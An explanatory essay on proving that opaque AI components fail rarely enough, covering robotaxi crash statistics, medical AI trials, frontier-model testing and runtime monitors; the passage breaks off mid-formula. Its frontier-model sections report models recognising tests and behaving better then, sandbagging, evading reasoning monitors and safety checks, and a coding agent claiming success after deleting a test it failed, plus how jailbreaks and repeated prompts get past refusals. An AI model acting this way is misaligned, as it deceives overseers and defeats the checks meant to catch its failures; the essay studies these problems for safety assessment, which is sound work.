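In the example of the icy truck, the network could miss one truck in 100 because most misses hurt nobody. *Modelling road hazards and the effect on AV safety of hazardous failures* (Popov, Buerkle and colleagues, 2022) applies this idea to motorway driving in general. In its model, an accident usually needs both a hazard on the road and a perception system that overlooks it. The paper takes the frequency of hazards from drone recordings of German motorways, which contained more than 16,000 moments when two vehicles could have been within five seconds of a collision.

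The target is one severe accident per 100,000 hours. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hazard arises once a minute and one in 1,000 overlooked hazards leads to a severe accident. The perception system would then face six million hazards in 100,000 hours and could overlook 1,000 of them, or one in 6,000. By the rule of three, engineers would need to test it on 18,000 hazards without a miss, which takes about 300 hours of driving. Testing for accidents directly would take 300,000 hours without a severe accident.

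The whole saving comes from the figure of one in 1,000, which 300 hours of driving can't confirm. That figure could be badly wrong if the network tends to overlook the most dangerous hazards. Popov and colleagues acknowledge that overlooked hazards may differ from the rest, perhaps in how long they last, but they don't model this. They also use a probability curve that simplifies the calculation but would fail a formal test of fit to the recordings. Where they had no data, they varied the numbers to see which ones matter, which is a sensible use of such a model early in a design.

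Engineers can also divide the target by scenario, with separate limits for junctions, roadworks, pedestrians at night and so on, but any scenario missing from the list will have no limit and no test. Dividing the target also lowers the overall confidence. If ten independent tests each support a claim with 95% confidence, the confidence that all ten claims hold is only about 60%. For 95% overall, each claim needs about 99.5%, which raises the 3 in the rule of three to 5.3.

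### Simulated miles

Simulation seems to remove the problem of testing time, since computers can drive a billion simulated miles in parallel. Butler and Finelli described one case where faster testing would work. If a system receives one input a day and a computer can test each input in a tenth of a second, testing for a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during ten hours of operation would take about 16 months.

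Littlewood and Strigini agreed in 2011 that faster computers had made very long tests feasible, but they pointed out that the simulator may not behave like the world, and that the oracle, the program or person that decides whether each result was correct, may be wrong. If engineers see a 10% chance that their simulator leaves out something that would push the real car's failure rate over the limit, they can't be more than 90% confident that the car meets the limit, however many miles they simulate.

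Simulated images are a particular worry for a neural network, because a simulated pedestrian that looks perfect to a person may be easier or harder for the network to detect than a real one. Engineers can check by filming 500 scenes on a test track and rebuilding each in the simulator. If the network misses the pedestrian in ten of the real scenes but only two of the simulated ones, the simulator understates the miss rate by a factor of five. They can't do this for events that nobody has filmed, which are often the ones they most want to simulate. Real cyclists may also behave in ways the simulator's programmers didn't expect.

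Waymo, the American robotaxi company, has used simulation in a more limited way. It reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and put its software in the place of the human drivers. The software avoided every crash in which it replaced the driver who started it, and 82% of those in which it replaced the other driver. The second result is more informative. The first is not very surprising, since alcohol can't impair software and Waymo designs its own to obey speed limits. But because the sample contains only crashes that people caused, it can't include any that only software would cause.

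Simulation is very good for finding failures and comparing two versions of a system. But a failure rate measured in simulation is only as reliable as the comparison between the simulation and real driving.

### What driverless cars have shown so far

When Kalra and Paddock wrote their report, Google's self-driving cars had covered 1.3 million miles, with trained drivers on board. Waymo, which grew out of that project, now drives more than four million miles a week with nobody at the wheel.

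*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) is the main peer-reviewed study, and it comes from Waymo's own researchers. They examined 56.7 million driverless miles, up to January 2025, and found significantly fewer crashes with injuries, with airbag deployments and with suspected serious injuries than human drivers would have had on similar roads in the same cities. There were 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions, with a 95% confidence interval from 87% to 99%.

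In June, Waymo (2026) extended the comparison to more than 220 million miles. The company's safety page, updated in September (Waymo, 2026), now covers 271.3 million miles driven up to the end of June. It reports 82% fewer crashes with any injury and 95% fewer with a serious injury or death. The 95% reduction implies about three crashes where human drivers would have had 58. Even allowing for luck, Waymo's expected number is below eight at 95% confidence.

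The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, did a separate analysis. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that over about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes that people would normally report to the police, and 81% fewer injury crashes, than human drivers. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the overall rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for people.

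The two analyses aren't fully independent, because the crash reports come from the companies and Waymo supplies its mileage voluntarily. No other company supplies mileage, so IIHS couldn't calculate their crash rates. Its researchers also had to judge which minor crashes a human driver would have reported. In San Francisco, they found 35% fewer reportable crashes than for human drivers, while Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes there. The two figures cover different crashes and periods, and Waymo adjusts its human benchmark for the parts of the city where its cars drive most. In Austin, IIHS found 4% more crashes than for human drivers, but the sample was small.

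Empty cars may also make the injury figures look better than they should. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) finds that Waymo drives nearly half its California miles without a passenger, and an empty car can injure only people outside it. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board, and crashes with airbag deployments also fell by 82%. This is a good answer for injuries overall, and the large fall in injuries to pedestrians and cyclists supports it.

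Waymo says it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant result on deaths, and it doesn't publish a separate count of them. Its 271.3 million miles are just short of the 275 million that Kalra and Paddock calculated, but that figure applies only if there are no deaths. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in another car. The Waymo was not at fault, but comparisons with human drivers normally count crashes regardless of fault.

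Still, Waymo's figures put a limit on its rate of fatal crashes. The category of serious injury or worse includes deaths, so at most three of Waymo's crashes were fatal. Three events in 271.3 million miles give an upper bound of about 2.9 per 100 million miles. That is more than twice the national death rate of 1.09, though the comparison is imperfect because the national rate includes motorways and motorcycles.

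The evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people than human drivers do is therefore strong. To conclude that they also kill fewer, one has to assume that their crashes are no more likely to be fatal than other serious crashes. This seems likely on city streets at moderate speeds. The assumption is riskier for motorways, where a single failure to see a stopped truck can kill several people. Waymo leaves motorways out of the comparison because it has driven few miles on them.

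### Tests of medical software

Medical tests are usually easier to evaluate because their tolerated error rates are in per cent. The trial of IDx-DR, an eye-screening system that the FDA authorised in 2018, enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care clinics (Abràmoff et al., 2018). The developers froze the software before the trial, and specialists graded more detailed images of the same eyes to establish who had diabetic retinopathy.

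Among the 819 people in the main analysis, the system caught 87.2% of those with the disease, against a preset goal of 85%. It correctly cleared 90.7% of those without it, against a goal of 82.5%. Only 198 people had the disease, so the 95% confidence interval for the first figure runs from 81.8% to 91.2%, and the true rate could be below the goal. Failures on rare forms of a disease are harder to rule out because fewer patients have them. If 30 patients had a dangerous variant and the system caught all 30, its miss rate for that variant could still be as high as 10%.

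A narrow interval doesn't help if the patients in the test differ from those the model will be used on. Epic's patient-record software, which many American hospitals use, included a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hospitals measure such models by the chance that the model scores a random patient with sepsis higher than a random patient without it. Guessing by coin toss would score 0.5, and Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83 for its model.

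Wong and colleagues tested Epic's sepsis model in 2021 on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an area under the ROC curve of 0.63, with a narrow confidence interval of 0.62 to 0.64. At the alert level they used, the model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, although it raised an alert for 18% of all patients. About one alert in eight was for a patient with sepsis. Epic responded that hospitals need to tune the model before they use it. Part of the gap between the Michigan result and Epic's own probably came from the definition of sepsis, since Epic had trained the model using billing codes, whereas the Michigan team used clinical criteria.

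The model was a logistic regression, which is far simpler than a neural network, so this problem isn't limited to opaque components. But with a simple model, people can consider whether each input means the same thing in the new hospital, while with a network they can only test it there.

### What the count depends on

Like a held-out test, the rule of three needs representative trials. If 1% of an airline's landings are at night and the test included none, the gear network could identify 30,000 raised wheels in a row correctly and still miss about one in 100 overall. Waymo's record has a similar gap, because the cities it covers get hardly any snow.

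The component must also stay the same. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a bad repair can make software worse by any amount, so engineers can't simply carry the old record over to the new version. Waymo's figures combine many software releases. At four million miles a week, a release in use for two months would cover about 35 million miles. Even if nobody died, the upper bound on that release's death rate would be 8.6 per 100 million miles. Serious-injury crashes are common enough to test each release, since human drivers would cause about seven over the same distance.

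The 3/n bound requires trials to be independent, or close to it. Bishop and colleagues treat each mile or trip as a separate trial, and consider this tolerable when accidents are rare. But cars with the same weights can all fail in the same fog. If a shared cause produces failures in bursts of ten, a record with no failures bounds only the rate of bursts, and the failure rate could be ten times 3/n.

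Finally, a test counts only the failures that somebody notices. If testers notice a fraction d of failures, a clean record of n trials gives an upper bound of 3/(dn) on the failure rate. People nearly always notice a death, but according to IIHS around half of all crashes go unreported. A wrong answer about a drug dose can be much harder to spot. If reviewers catch one such error in ten, three million answers without a known error give an upper bound of one in 100,000, rather than the one in a million they would give if reviewers caught every error. A frontier model that can recognise a test is harder still to assess, because it may not make the error while anyone is checking.

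## What clean test results show about frontier models

Suppose a developer sends a frontier model 3 million test requests and gets no dangerous answers. By the rule of three, the developer can be 95% confident that the model answers fewer than one request in a million dangerously. If people send it a billion requests a day, it could still give nearly 1,000 dangerous answers a day.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) notes that a test set typically contains hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. By the rule of three, a clean result on 1,000 queries is compatible with 3 million failures in a billion requests. At a billion requests a day, lowering that limit to one failure a day would take 3 billion clean trials. This would be expensive but possible, because many copies of a model can answer test requests at once. The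 rule of three has other conditions, though, and extra spending does less to meet them.

### When people search for the failures

The trials must resemble real use, and real use of a frontier model includes people who want it to fail. As an invented example, suppose a model explains how to make a poison whenever the question is written as a crossword clue, and one ordinary request in 10 million is written that way. A test on 3 million ordinary requests has about a 74% chance of missing the flaw. At a billion ordinary requests a day, the flaw causes about 100 failures a day, nearly all of them for people doing crosswords. Then somebody posts the trick on a forum, and 5,000 people a day try it. Failures rise to about 5,100 a day although the model hasn't changed, and most of the answers now go to people who might use them.

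A model's average failure rate depends on its users as well as the model itself, and the users can change suddenly. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) gives this as a reason to care about very rare inputs. Jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past a model's refusals, can make such inputs common.

Attackers can also send the same prompt many times. Most models answer with some randomness, and Jones and colleagues found that prompts that a model nearly always refuses sometimes produce useful instructions. If a prompt works once in 1,000 attempts, someone who sends it 3,000 times has a 95% chance of at least one success, by the rule of three.

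Measuring how much skilled effort it takes to find any input that makes the model fail is more useful than measuring its failure rate. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the company had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1. Such a result is evidence about attackers with skill, time and tools similar to the testers', but it can't be converted into a failure rate.

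### When a model can recognise a test

Statistical testing also assumes that the component behaves the same way in the test as in use. Regulators have seen this assumption fail with ordinary software. In 2015, Volkswagen admitted that millions of its diesel cars contained code that recognised a laboratory emissions test and turned the pollution controls fully on only then. Engineers had written that code on purpose, and others could eventually find and read it.

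A frontier model can acquire something similar without anyone writing it. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell when it is being tested, which may change how it behaves. Researchers measure this by showing a model a transcript and asking whether it came from a test or real use.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models could distinguish tests from real use, using 413 test transcripts and 333 real ones. Each model's score is the chance that it rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. Scores ranged from 0.76 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. In each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families, the newest model tested scored highest, and all three companies have since released stronger models.

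These scores depend on how they are measured. Questions that bring out the ability in one model can do little for another, so the team chose up to five questions for each model. The scores also depend on which model wrote the replies in the real transcripts. In one comparison, all the models rated those by Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use. The method also assumes that models answer the questions honestly, and Li and colleagues note that nobody has tested this assumption.

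In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI compared GPT-5.2's behaviour in real conversations with ChatGPT users to its behaviour in standard tests. They also had the model regenerate the last reply in old conversations. A separate copy of GPT-5.2 then classified each transcript, and other copies searched the model's written reasoning for signs of awareness.

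| Source of the transcripts | Classified as a test | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Reasoning about oversight or grading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Real conversations with a new last reply | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming (pursuing hidden goals) | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-Bench, a coding test | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |

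The first column measures what the model can do when asked, and the other two measure what it does unprompted. Much of the recognition relied on obvious cues, such as exam-style questions. Developers could remove these cues, but they would have to keep finding new ones as models improve.

The ability to recognize tests has spread quickly among frontier models. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being in a test about 20% of the time early in training and 80% by the end. According to Chow's *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (2026), Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American models within months. A model may also detect a test without mentioning it. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), a simple classifier could distinguish test prompts from real ones using the internal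 activity of each of the six models examined.

### Does recognising a test change what the model does?

Recognising a test would do no harm if a model behaved the same either way. Researchers have checked whether models do by changing what a model is told and by changing its internal state.

In November, the pseudonymous researcher peralice put Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment built to tempt models into cheating (*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, 2026). The model took the forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% after peralice added one line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. This was a few days' work on one environment, and peralice calls it tentative, but the drop for Fable 5.2 is large.

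An OpenAI study, *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), found a different pattern when it looked at how six models respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six behaved worse in the safety tests than in comparable real situations. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it the test's correct purpose substantially improved its results, while telling it a wrong purpose worsened them. The gap between tests and real use was widest for the models that most often guessed the purpose wrongly.

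Scores on tests of ability can also be too high. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases where the model worked out which web-search test it was taking and decrypted the answers.

Developers can also suppress the internal activity associated with recognising a test. When Anthropic did this to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model mentioned tests less and misbehaved more, according to a FAR.AI talk, *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*. *Evaluation Awareness*, an online summary of the results, reports that a similar experiment made Claude Mythos Preview more willing to help with misuse but had limited effects on deception and power-seeking. Altering a network's internal state may have other effects on the model, and these could have caused some of the extra misbehaviour.

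In 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's reviewers linked internal signs of test awareness to a choice the model made, up from 32–36% for three earlier models. cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company doesn't say how much the awareness changed behaviour, or in which direction. The objection is fair. Reviewers could correct for the effect if they knew, for example, that tests made a model look twice as safe as it is, but studies so far disagree even about the direction.

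The rule of three gives a rough estimate of the worst case. Suppose a model behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test, and it recognises 99% of the 3 million trials. Only the other 30,000 trials provide evidence about real use, so the upper bound on the failure rate rises from one in a million to one in 10,000. If it recognises 99.99%, the share of scheming tests that GPT-5.2 classified correctly, 300 informative trials remain and the bound is one in 100. No one has shown that any current model behaves this way, but a clean score can't rule it out, and running more trials of the same kind would lower the bound very slowly.

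### Failures that nobody notices

A clean record is also weaker evidence of safety when failures go unnoticed, and a frontier model's failures are often hidden in work that looks finished. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe cases of misrepresented success in about 2% of them. In one, the model said it had converted a set of tests, but it had deleted one that it failed to convert.

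Even experts can miss such failures when looking for them. When peralice's automatic graders marked some of Fable 5.2's work as cheating, the model's explanation was so plausible that the graders seemed to be wrong. On closer inspection, the code used different numbers from the ones the model had reported.

Other harms are discovered late. Attackers may take a year to find a security hole that a model left in a program, and by then the developer has replaced the model several times. Three months without an incident would be almost no evidence that such a failure hadn't occurred. Someone planning an attack could also spread harmless-looking questions over several accounts and months, and investigators might never connect the attack to the model. For these harms, testers have to grade the model's answers instead of waiting for incidents, so they must decide in advance what a dangerous answer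 looks like.

### Replaying real conversations

The method that Williams and colleagues used on GPT-5.2 is one of the better responses to these problems. Developers take a sample of recent conversations, cut each one off after a user message, and have the unreleased model write the next reply. Grader models then count the bad replies. Developers use the counts as a forecast, which they can check after release.

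The team studied about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026, and forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour for GPT-5.4. OpenAI's older tests, which use prompts chosen for their difficulty, cover only some of these kinds. In the 13 cases where the two methods could be compared directly and the rate changed by at least half, replay predicted the direction of the change in 12 and the older tests in seven. Most of replay's forecasts across releases were within a factor of two to five of the true rate.

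The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched for something. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the prediction. The team attributes most of the large errors to differences between the replay software and the live product. Overall, replay did no better than assuming that each rate would stay the same as the previous model's, but it did do better when rates changed, which is when a developer most needs a forecast.

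Replay is harder when the model can act, because rerunning old commands on live systems could cause the damage testers want to avoid. So OpenAI had another model simulate the tools' responses. A third model then tried to pick out the real session from the simulated one. It chose the simulated session 49.5% of the time, close to chance, when the simulating model could consult the original session and a copy of the code, among other things. Without these aids, the figure was 11.6%.

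The table above suggests that replay largely removes the signs of a test. But GPT-5.2 was continuing its own conversations in those results, while a new model has to continue conversations that an older model began. Li and colleagues found that models respond to differences in how other models write, so a capable model might eventually notice that another model wrote the earlier part of the conversation.

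Replay also depends on next month's users being like last month's. This assumption is reasonable for everyday use, but much less so for attackers, who adapt to each model, or for abilities that no earlier user could have asked for. Replay doesn't solve the problem of scale either. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. A replay of one million would miss it about 90% of the time.

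Outside evaluators rarely have private traffic to replay, but WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, is good enough for a rough independent check. Forecasts based on it were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.8 for those based on OpenAI's own data.

### Releasing the model in stages

A developer can also gather evidence from real use by releasing a model in stages, much as a robotaxi company expands its fleet. Suppose the new model handles 1% of a billion daily requests for 30 days, and the developer finds no dangerous answers. Those 300 million requests give an upper bound on the failure rate of one in 100 million, or ten failures a day after full release. If the developer notices only one failure in ten, the bound is 100 a day.

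Evaluation awareness matters less with real requests than in a test. After incidents in its own use of a model for long tasks, OpenAI paused that use, rebuilt its safeguards and turned the incidents into new tests. Improving results on those tests led to safer behaviour in service.

Anthropic stages access partly according to who the users are. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have the same weights, but the general public gets Fable, which has more safeguards, and only vetted people and organisations get direct access to Mythos. In internal use, monitoring caught the model getting around safety checks in fewer than 0.01% of completions, and it did so to finish the user's task. At that rate, a billion completions could include up to 100,000 such cases.

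Staged release relies on early users resembling later ones, the developer noticing failures in time, and the first failure being tolerable. Vetting early users weakens the first assumption, because it excludes the people most likely to attack the model. The third assumption is false for a catastrophic failure, because the developer would discover it only after the harm had occurred.

### Forecasting rare behaviour from a small test

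Another approach gets more information out of each test prompt. Jones and colleagues estimate a prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that the model gives a bad answer to it, instead of only recording whether it produced one. If that probability is one in 10,000, the model will almost certainly pass an ordinary test with that prompt, but the estimate still suggests that a slightly different prompt might elicit a bad answer more often.

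Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that one prompt in n reaches or exceeds. The method assumes that for large n

log(−log Q(n)) = c − k log n

where c and k are constants that the researchers fit to the ten highest probabilities in the test. To take invented numbers, suppose one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. The formula says that it will shrink by a third again with each further factor of ten, to 2.7 and then 1.8. So one prompt in 100,000 should get a bad answer about one time in 60. An ordinary test with 1,000 prompts would almost certainly have come back clean.

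The researchers tried this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the versions of both from before safety training. From tests of 100 to 1,000 prompts, they forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and it was too low 34% of the time. Some errors were much larger, and the average was a factor of about 50. Most of these experiments measured the probability of one exact sentence. In a smaller experiment that counted any answer containing a key term, the average error was only a factor of about 1.5.

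These forecasts covered at most a thousand times as many prompts as the test. Going from 1,000 prompts to a billion a day means extrapolating by a factor of a million, and nobody has checked the formula over that range. It also assumes that the rarest failures continue the pattern of the less rare ones. The crossword trick might not, because a test without any crossword clues could contain no hint of it. Like replay, the method also assumes that later prompts come from the same source as the test prompts, so it doesn't cover attackers who adapt.

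Wu and Hilton studied even rarer events in much smaller models, with one to four layers. They asked how often a model would output a particular word, or piece of a word, on inputs drawn from a simple random source. They found the true probabilities, between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, by running each model on about 4.3 billion inputs. They then tested each estimation method with only 65,536 runs, too few to measure such probabilities by ordinary sampling.

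The more successful methods search for inputs that cause the rare output, then correct for having searched. They work only if the search finds what triggers the output. Suppose a trigger word appears in one in a million ordinary inputs, and testers put it in half of theirs. The trigger is then 500,000 times more common in the test. If 5% of the test inputs produce the output, and all of those contain the trigger, the testers divide 5% by 500,000 to get the true rate of one in 10 million.

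The other approach doesn't need an example of the failure. It records the model's internal activity on ordinary inputs, splits each record into two parts, and combines every first part with every second part. From 65,536 records, this makes about 4.3 billion artificial ones, some of which may produce the rare output. This approach was less accurate than the first, but still better than ordinary sampling. It assumes that the two parts vary independently, and *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) warns that estimates can be biased when they don't.

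Both approaches are still far from usable in a safety case. They need an exact mathematical description of the inputs, and no one can write one for what people type into a frontier model.

### Testing for an ability the model lacks

A model can't give help that is beyond its abilities, so a test showing that it lacks a dangerous ability would hold however many people use the model and however hard attackers search for ways to misuse it. Suppose experts set 50 tasks that represent the hard steps, and the model solves none. By the rule of three, its success rate on such tasks is below 6% with 95% confidence. That may be low enough if an attacker has to complete many steps in a row without being able to check them, but not if the attacker can check the results and try again.

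Developers have to measure what the model could do rather than what it is willing to do. Anthropic runs some of its tests on a "helpful-only" version without safeguards, so that refusals aren't mistaken for inability. Testers also have to supply good tools and prompts, since an attacker may find better ones later.

This kind of evidence is becoming scarcer as models improve. Anthropic judges that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon. It still argues, "with some uncertainty", that the model can't replace the rare experts needed to develop new ones. The model scored too high on a test of running influence campaigns for the test to distinguish between levels of ability, and Anthropic called the result inconclusive. In August, after testing its GPT-6 Astra model, OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of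 critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical hacking abilities.

A low score is evidence that a model cannot do a task only if the model was not sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming. Running more trials does not help, because a model that can deliberately fail 50 tasks can also deliberately fail 5,000.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) tested whether people can detect sandbagging. A red team prepared five models, some of which it had trained to underperform on certain tests, and a blue team tried to identify them but could not do so reliably. Training the models on a correct example of the task brought out the hidden ability, but it sometimes improved the honest models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. Such training is still useful for a safety case, where establishing what a model can do matters more than establishing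 why it hid the ability.

People had trained those models to underperform, and there is little evidence that frontier models do it unprompted. Anthropic's monitoring of Mythos 5.1 found no instances. OpenAI found that Astra-class models could evade the monitors that read their reasoning, mostly when testers instructed them to. But according to Transformer, OpenAI wrote in Astra's system card that if the model tried to sandbag covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it". Transformer also reported that one of the company's monitoring researchers said he was very worried that Astra was already doing so on some safety work. A developer that would likely miss covert sandbagging needs other evidence before it treats a low score as reassurance, though it can still treat a high score as a warning.

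## Adding runtime monitors and a safe fallback

When neither training records nor tests can show that an opaque component fails rarely enough, engineers can try to make its failures harmless. They add simpler parts that check the component during operation and take over when necessary. The safety case then relies less on the opaque component and more on parts that people can read and verify.

In its 2024 concept paper, EASA accepts that some applicants may be unable to open the "AI black box" far enough. It lets them reduce the remaining risk by monitoring the component's output and switching to a traditional backup. These measures can make up for gaps in learning assurance or explainability, but not for a weak safety assessment or poor information security.

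### How runtime assurance works

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes an incident in May 2016 in which a student pilot passed out during a hard turn in an F-16 over Arizona. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system predicted that the aircraft would hit the ground, rolled the wings level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the desert. The system could do this without identifying why the pilot had stopped flying properly.

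The same arrangement works with a neural network in the pilot's place. It is called runtime assurance, and its best-known form is the Simplex architecture, which *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating engineering work, traces to a 2001 article by Sha. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), usually known as F3269, sets out the pattern for aviation. In a self-driving car on a motorway, the parts might be:

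- Complex function: a neural network chooses the speed and steering.
- Safety monitor: a short program uses a laser scanner to measure the distance to the nearest solid object in the lane, and compares it with the distance the car needs to stop.
- Switch: the network's commands go to the car until the monitor finds that the distance is too short, and the switch then disconnects the network.
- Safe fallback, which ASTM calls the recovery function: another short program brakes hard and keeps the car in its lane.

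Engineers can verify everything except the network. The monitor only has to detect that something solid is there, not recognise what it is. Hobbs and colleagues point out that the resulting guarantee holds whatever the main controller does, so retraining the network doesn't mean verifying the monitor again. They still want some confidence in the main controller, and see runtime assurance as an addition to it.

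The guarantee covers only the hazard that the monitor checks. This monitor would let the car drift into the next lane if that lane were empty, or drive the wrong way up a slip road. The guarantee also depends on the monitor's physical assumptions being correct. If the monitor assumes that the car can brake at 6 m/s², it calculates a braking distance of about 109 metres from 130 km/h. On an icy road that allows only 2 m/s², the car needs about 326 metres.

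ASTM requires the parts that provide the protection to meet the design assurance level set by the safety assessment. A monitor that guards against a hazardous failure would normally need DAL B. In Europe, a network remains capped at DAL C even with a monitor.

Verifying the fallback can also be difficult, for example when several aircraft have to avoid one another at once. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes a system whose fallback doesn't have to be verified in advance. The system checks the fallback's plan during operation, and lets the main controller act only while a plan that has passed the check remains available. If the next plan fails, the aircraft follow the last one that passed. The team proved that this is safe if the model of how the aircraft move is accurate, and used it to prevent collisions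 in simulated groups of F-16s flown by neural networks that sometimes gave unsafe commands.

### The time needed to switch

A monitor has to act while the fallback can still prevent the accident. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which hasn't hit anything yet but can't brake in time. Engineers therefore have to find the smaller set of situations from which the fallback can always keep the car safe, and make the monitor act before the car leaves that set.

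For the motorway car and a stationary obstacle, the boundary is the distance

d = vτ + v² / (2a)

where v is the speed, a is the braking rate, and τ is the total delay before the brakes take effect. Suppose the monitor needs 0.3 seconds for three consistent readings, the switch takes 0.1 seconds and the brakes take 0.4 seconds to bite. At 130 km/h, the car travels 29 metres during the delay and another 109 while braking, so the monitor must act at 138 metres. If engineers set the boundary at 120 metres, the car will hit the obstacle at about 52 km/h, even though every part worked as designed.

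The F-16 was losing more than 900 feet a second on average. At that rate, a further delay of about three seconds would have used up its remaining height.

Setting the boundary further out gives the fallback more time but causes more false alarms. A monitor that makes ten checks a second makes 36,000 an hour, so one false alarm per million checks means an unnecessary emergency stop about every 28 hours of driving. Popov and colleagues note that such braking can create a hazard by surprising the drivers behind. Requiring three readings in a row filters out random glitches, but not several seconds of false readings caused by a cloud of steam. Each extra reading also reduces the distance left for braking by 3.6 metres.

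### Why the failure rates can't simply be multiplied

Suppose a network makes a dangerous error once in 1,000 demands (occasions when it has to get something right), and its monitor misses one dangerous error in 100. If the monitor's failures are independent of the network's, a dangerous error gets through once in 100,000 demands.

But the monitor may fail in the same situations as the network. Over a million demands, the network makes 1,000 dangerous errors. If the monitor misses 20% of them, 200 get through instead of ten, which is one in every 5,000 demands.

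The monitor can have the same average performance in both cases. Over the million demands, there are 10,000 on which it would miss an error if the network made one. The joint failure rate depends on how many of those 10,000 coincide with the network's 1,000 errors. In the bad case, the correlation between the two kinds of failure is only about 0.06, where 0 means no connection and 1 means that they always coincide. Engineers could easily overlook a correlation that small, even though it makes the system 20 times more dangerous.

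Engineers have to test the monitor on errors the network really makes, since errors invented by testers may be easier to spot. By the rule of three, they need 300 real errors without a miss to show that the monitor misses fewer than one in 100. Collecting 300 errors takes about 300,000 demands. Testing the whole system directly would also take 300,000 demands to show a failure rate below one in 100,000, without assuming that the network and monitor fail independently. So the monitor saves no testing unless engineers can find the network's errors faster, perhaps in simulation, or have other good reasons to believe that the two fail independently.

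### Kinds of monitor

Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote template safety arguments for Britain's defence laboratory, sort monitors by whether they track a component's behaviour, its environment or its internal health. A second channel or a person can also act as the monitor. The options for the landing-gear network might look like this.

| Monitor | How it could check the gear network | An error it would miss |
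|---|---|---|
| Limit on outputs | Reject an answer that changes from "down" to "not down" and back within a second, because the legs can't move that fast | A wrong answer that stays the same |
| Out-of-distribution detector | Flag a picture unlike those in training | A wrong answer on a familiar-looking picture |
| Stability check | Alter the picture slightly and see whether the answer changes | A wrong answer that the network gives consistently |
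| Second channel | Compare the answer with the old gear switches | An error when ice has coated the lens and jammed a switch |
| Human supervisor | Ask the pilot to look at the picture | An error when the pilot has stopped looking carefully |

Limits on outputs are usually the easiest to verify, because a few lines of ordinary code can enforce them. They work best for quantities with a known safe range, such as speed or distance. Bloomfield and colleagues warn that a network's output may change sharply after a tiny change in its input and still stay within the permitted range, so the monitor will not detect the problem.

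Detecting out-of-distribution inputs is much harder. A light sensor can detect when it is too dark for the camera, but not when a picture differs subtly from the training data. Bloomfield and colleagues cite a study that found more than 50 ways to measure confidence for a single task, judging depth from pairs of images.

One method trains the network to produce a confidence value c along with its prediction P. During training, the developers don't score P itself. They score

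cP + (1 − c)T

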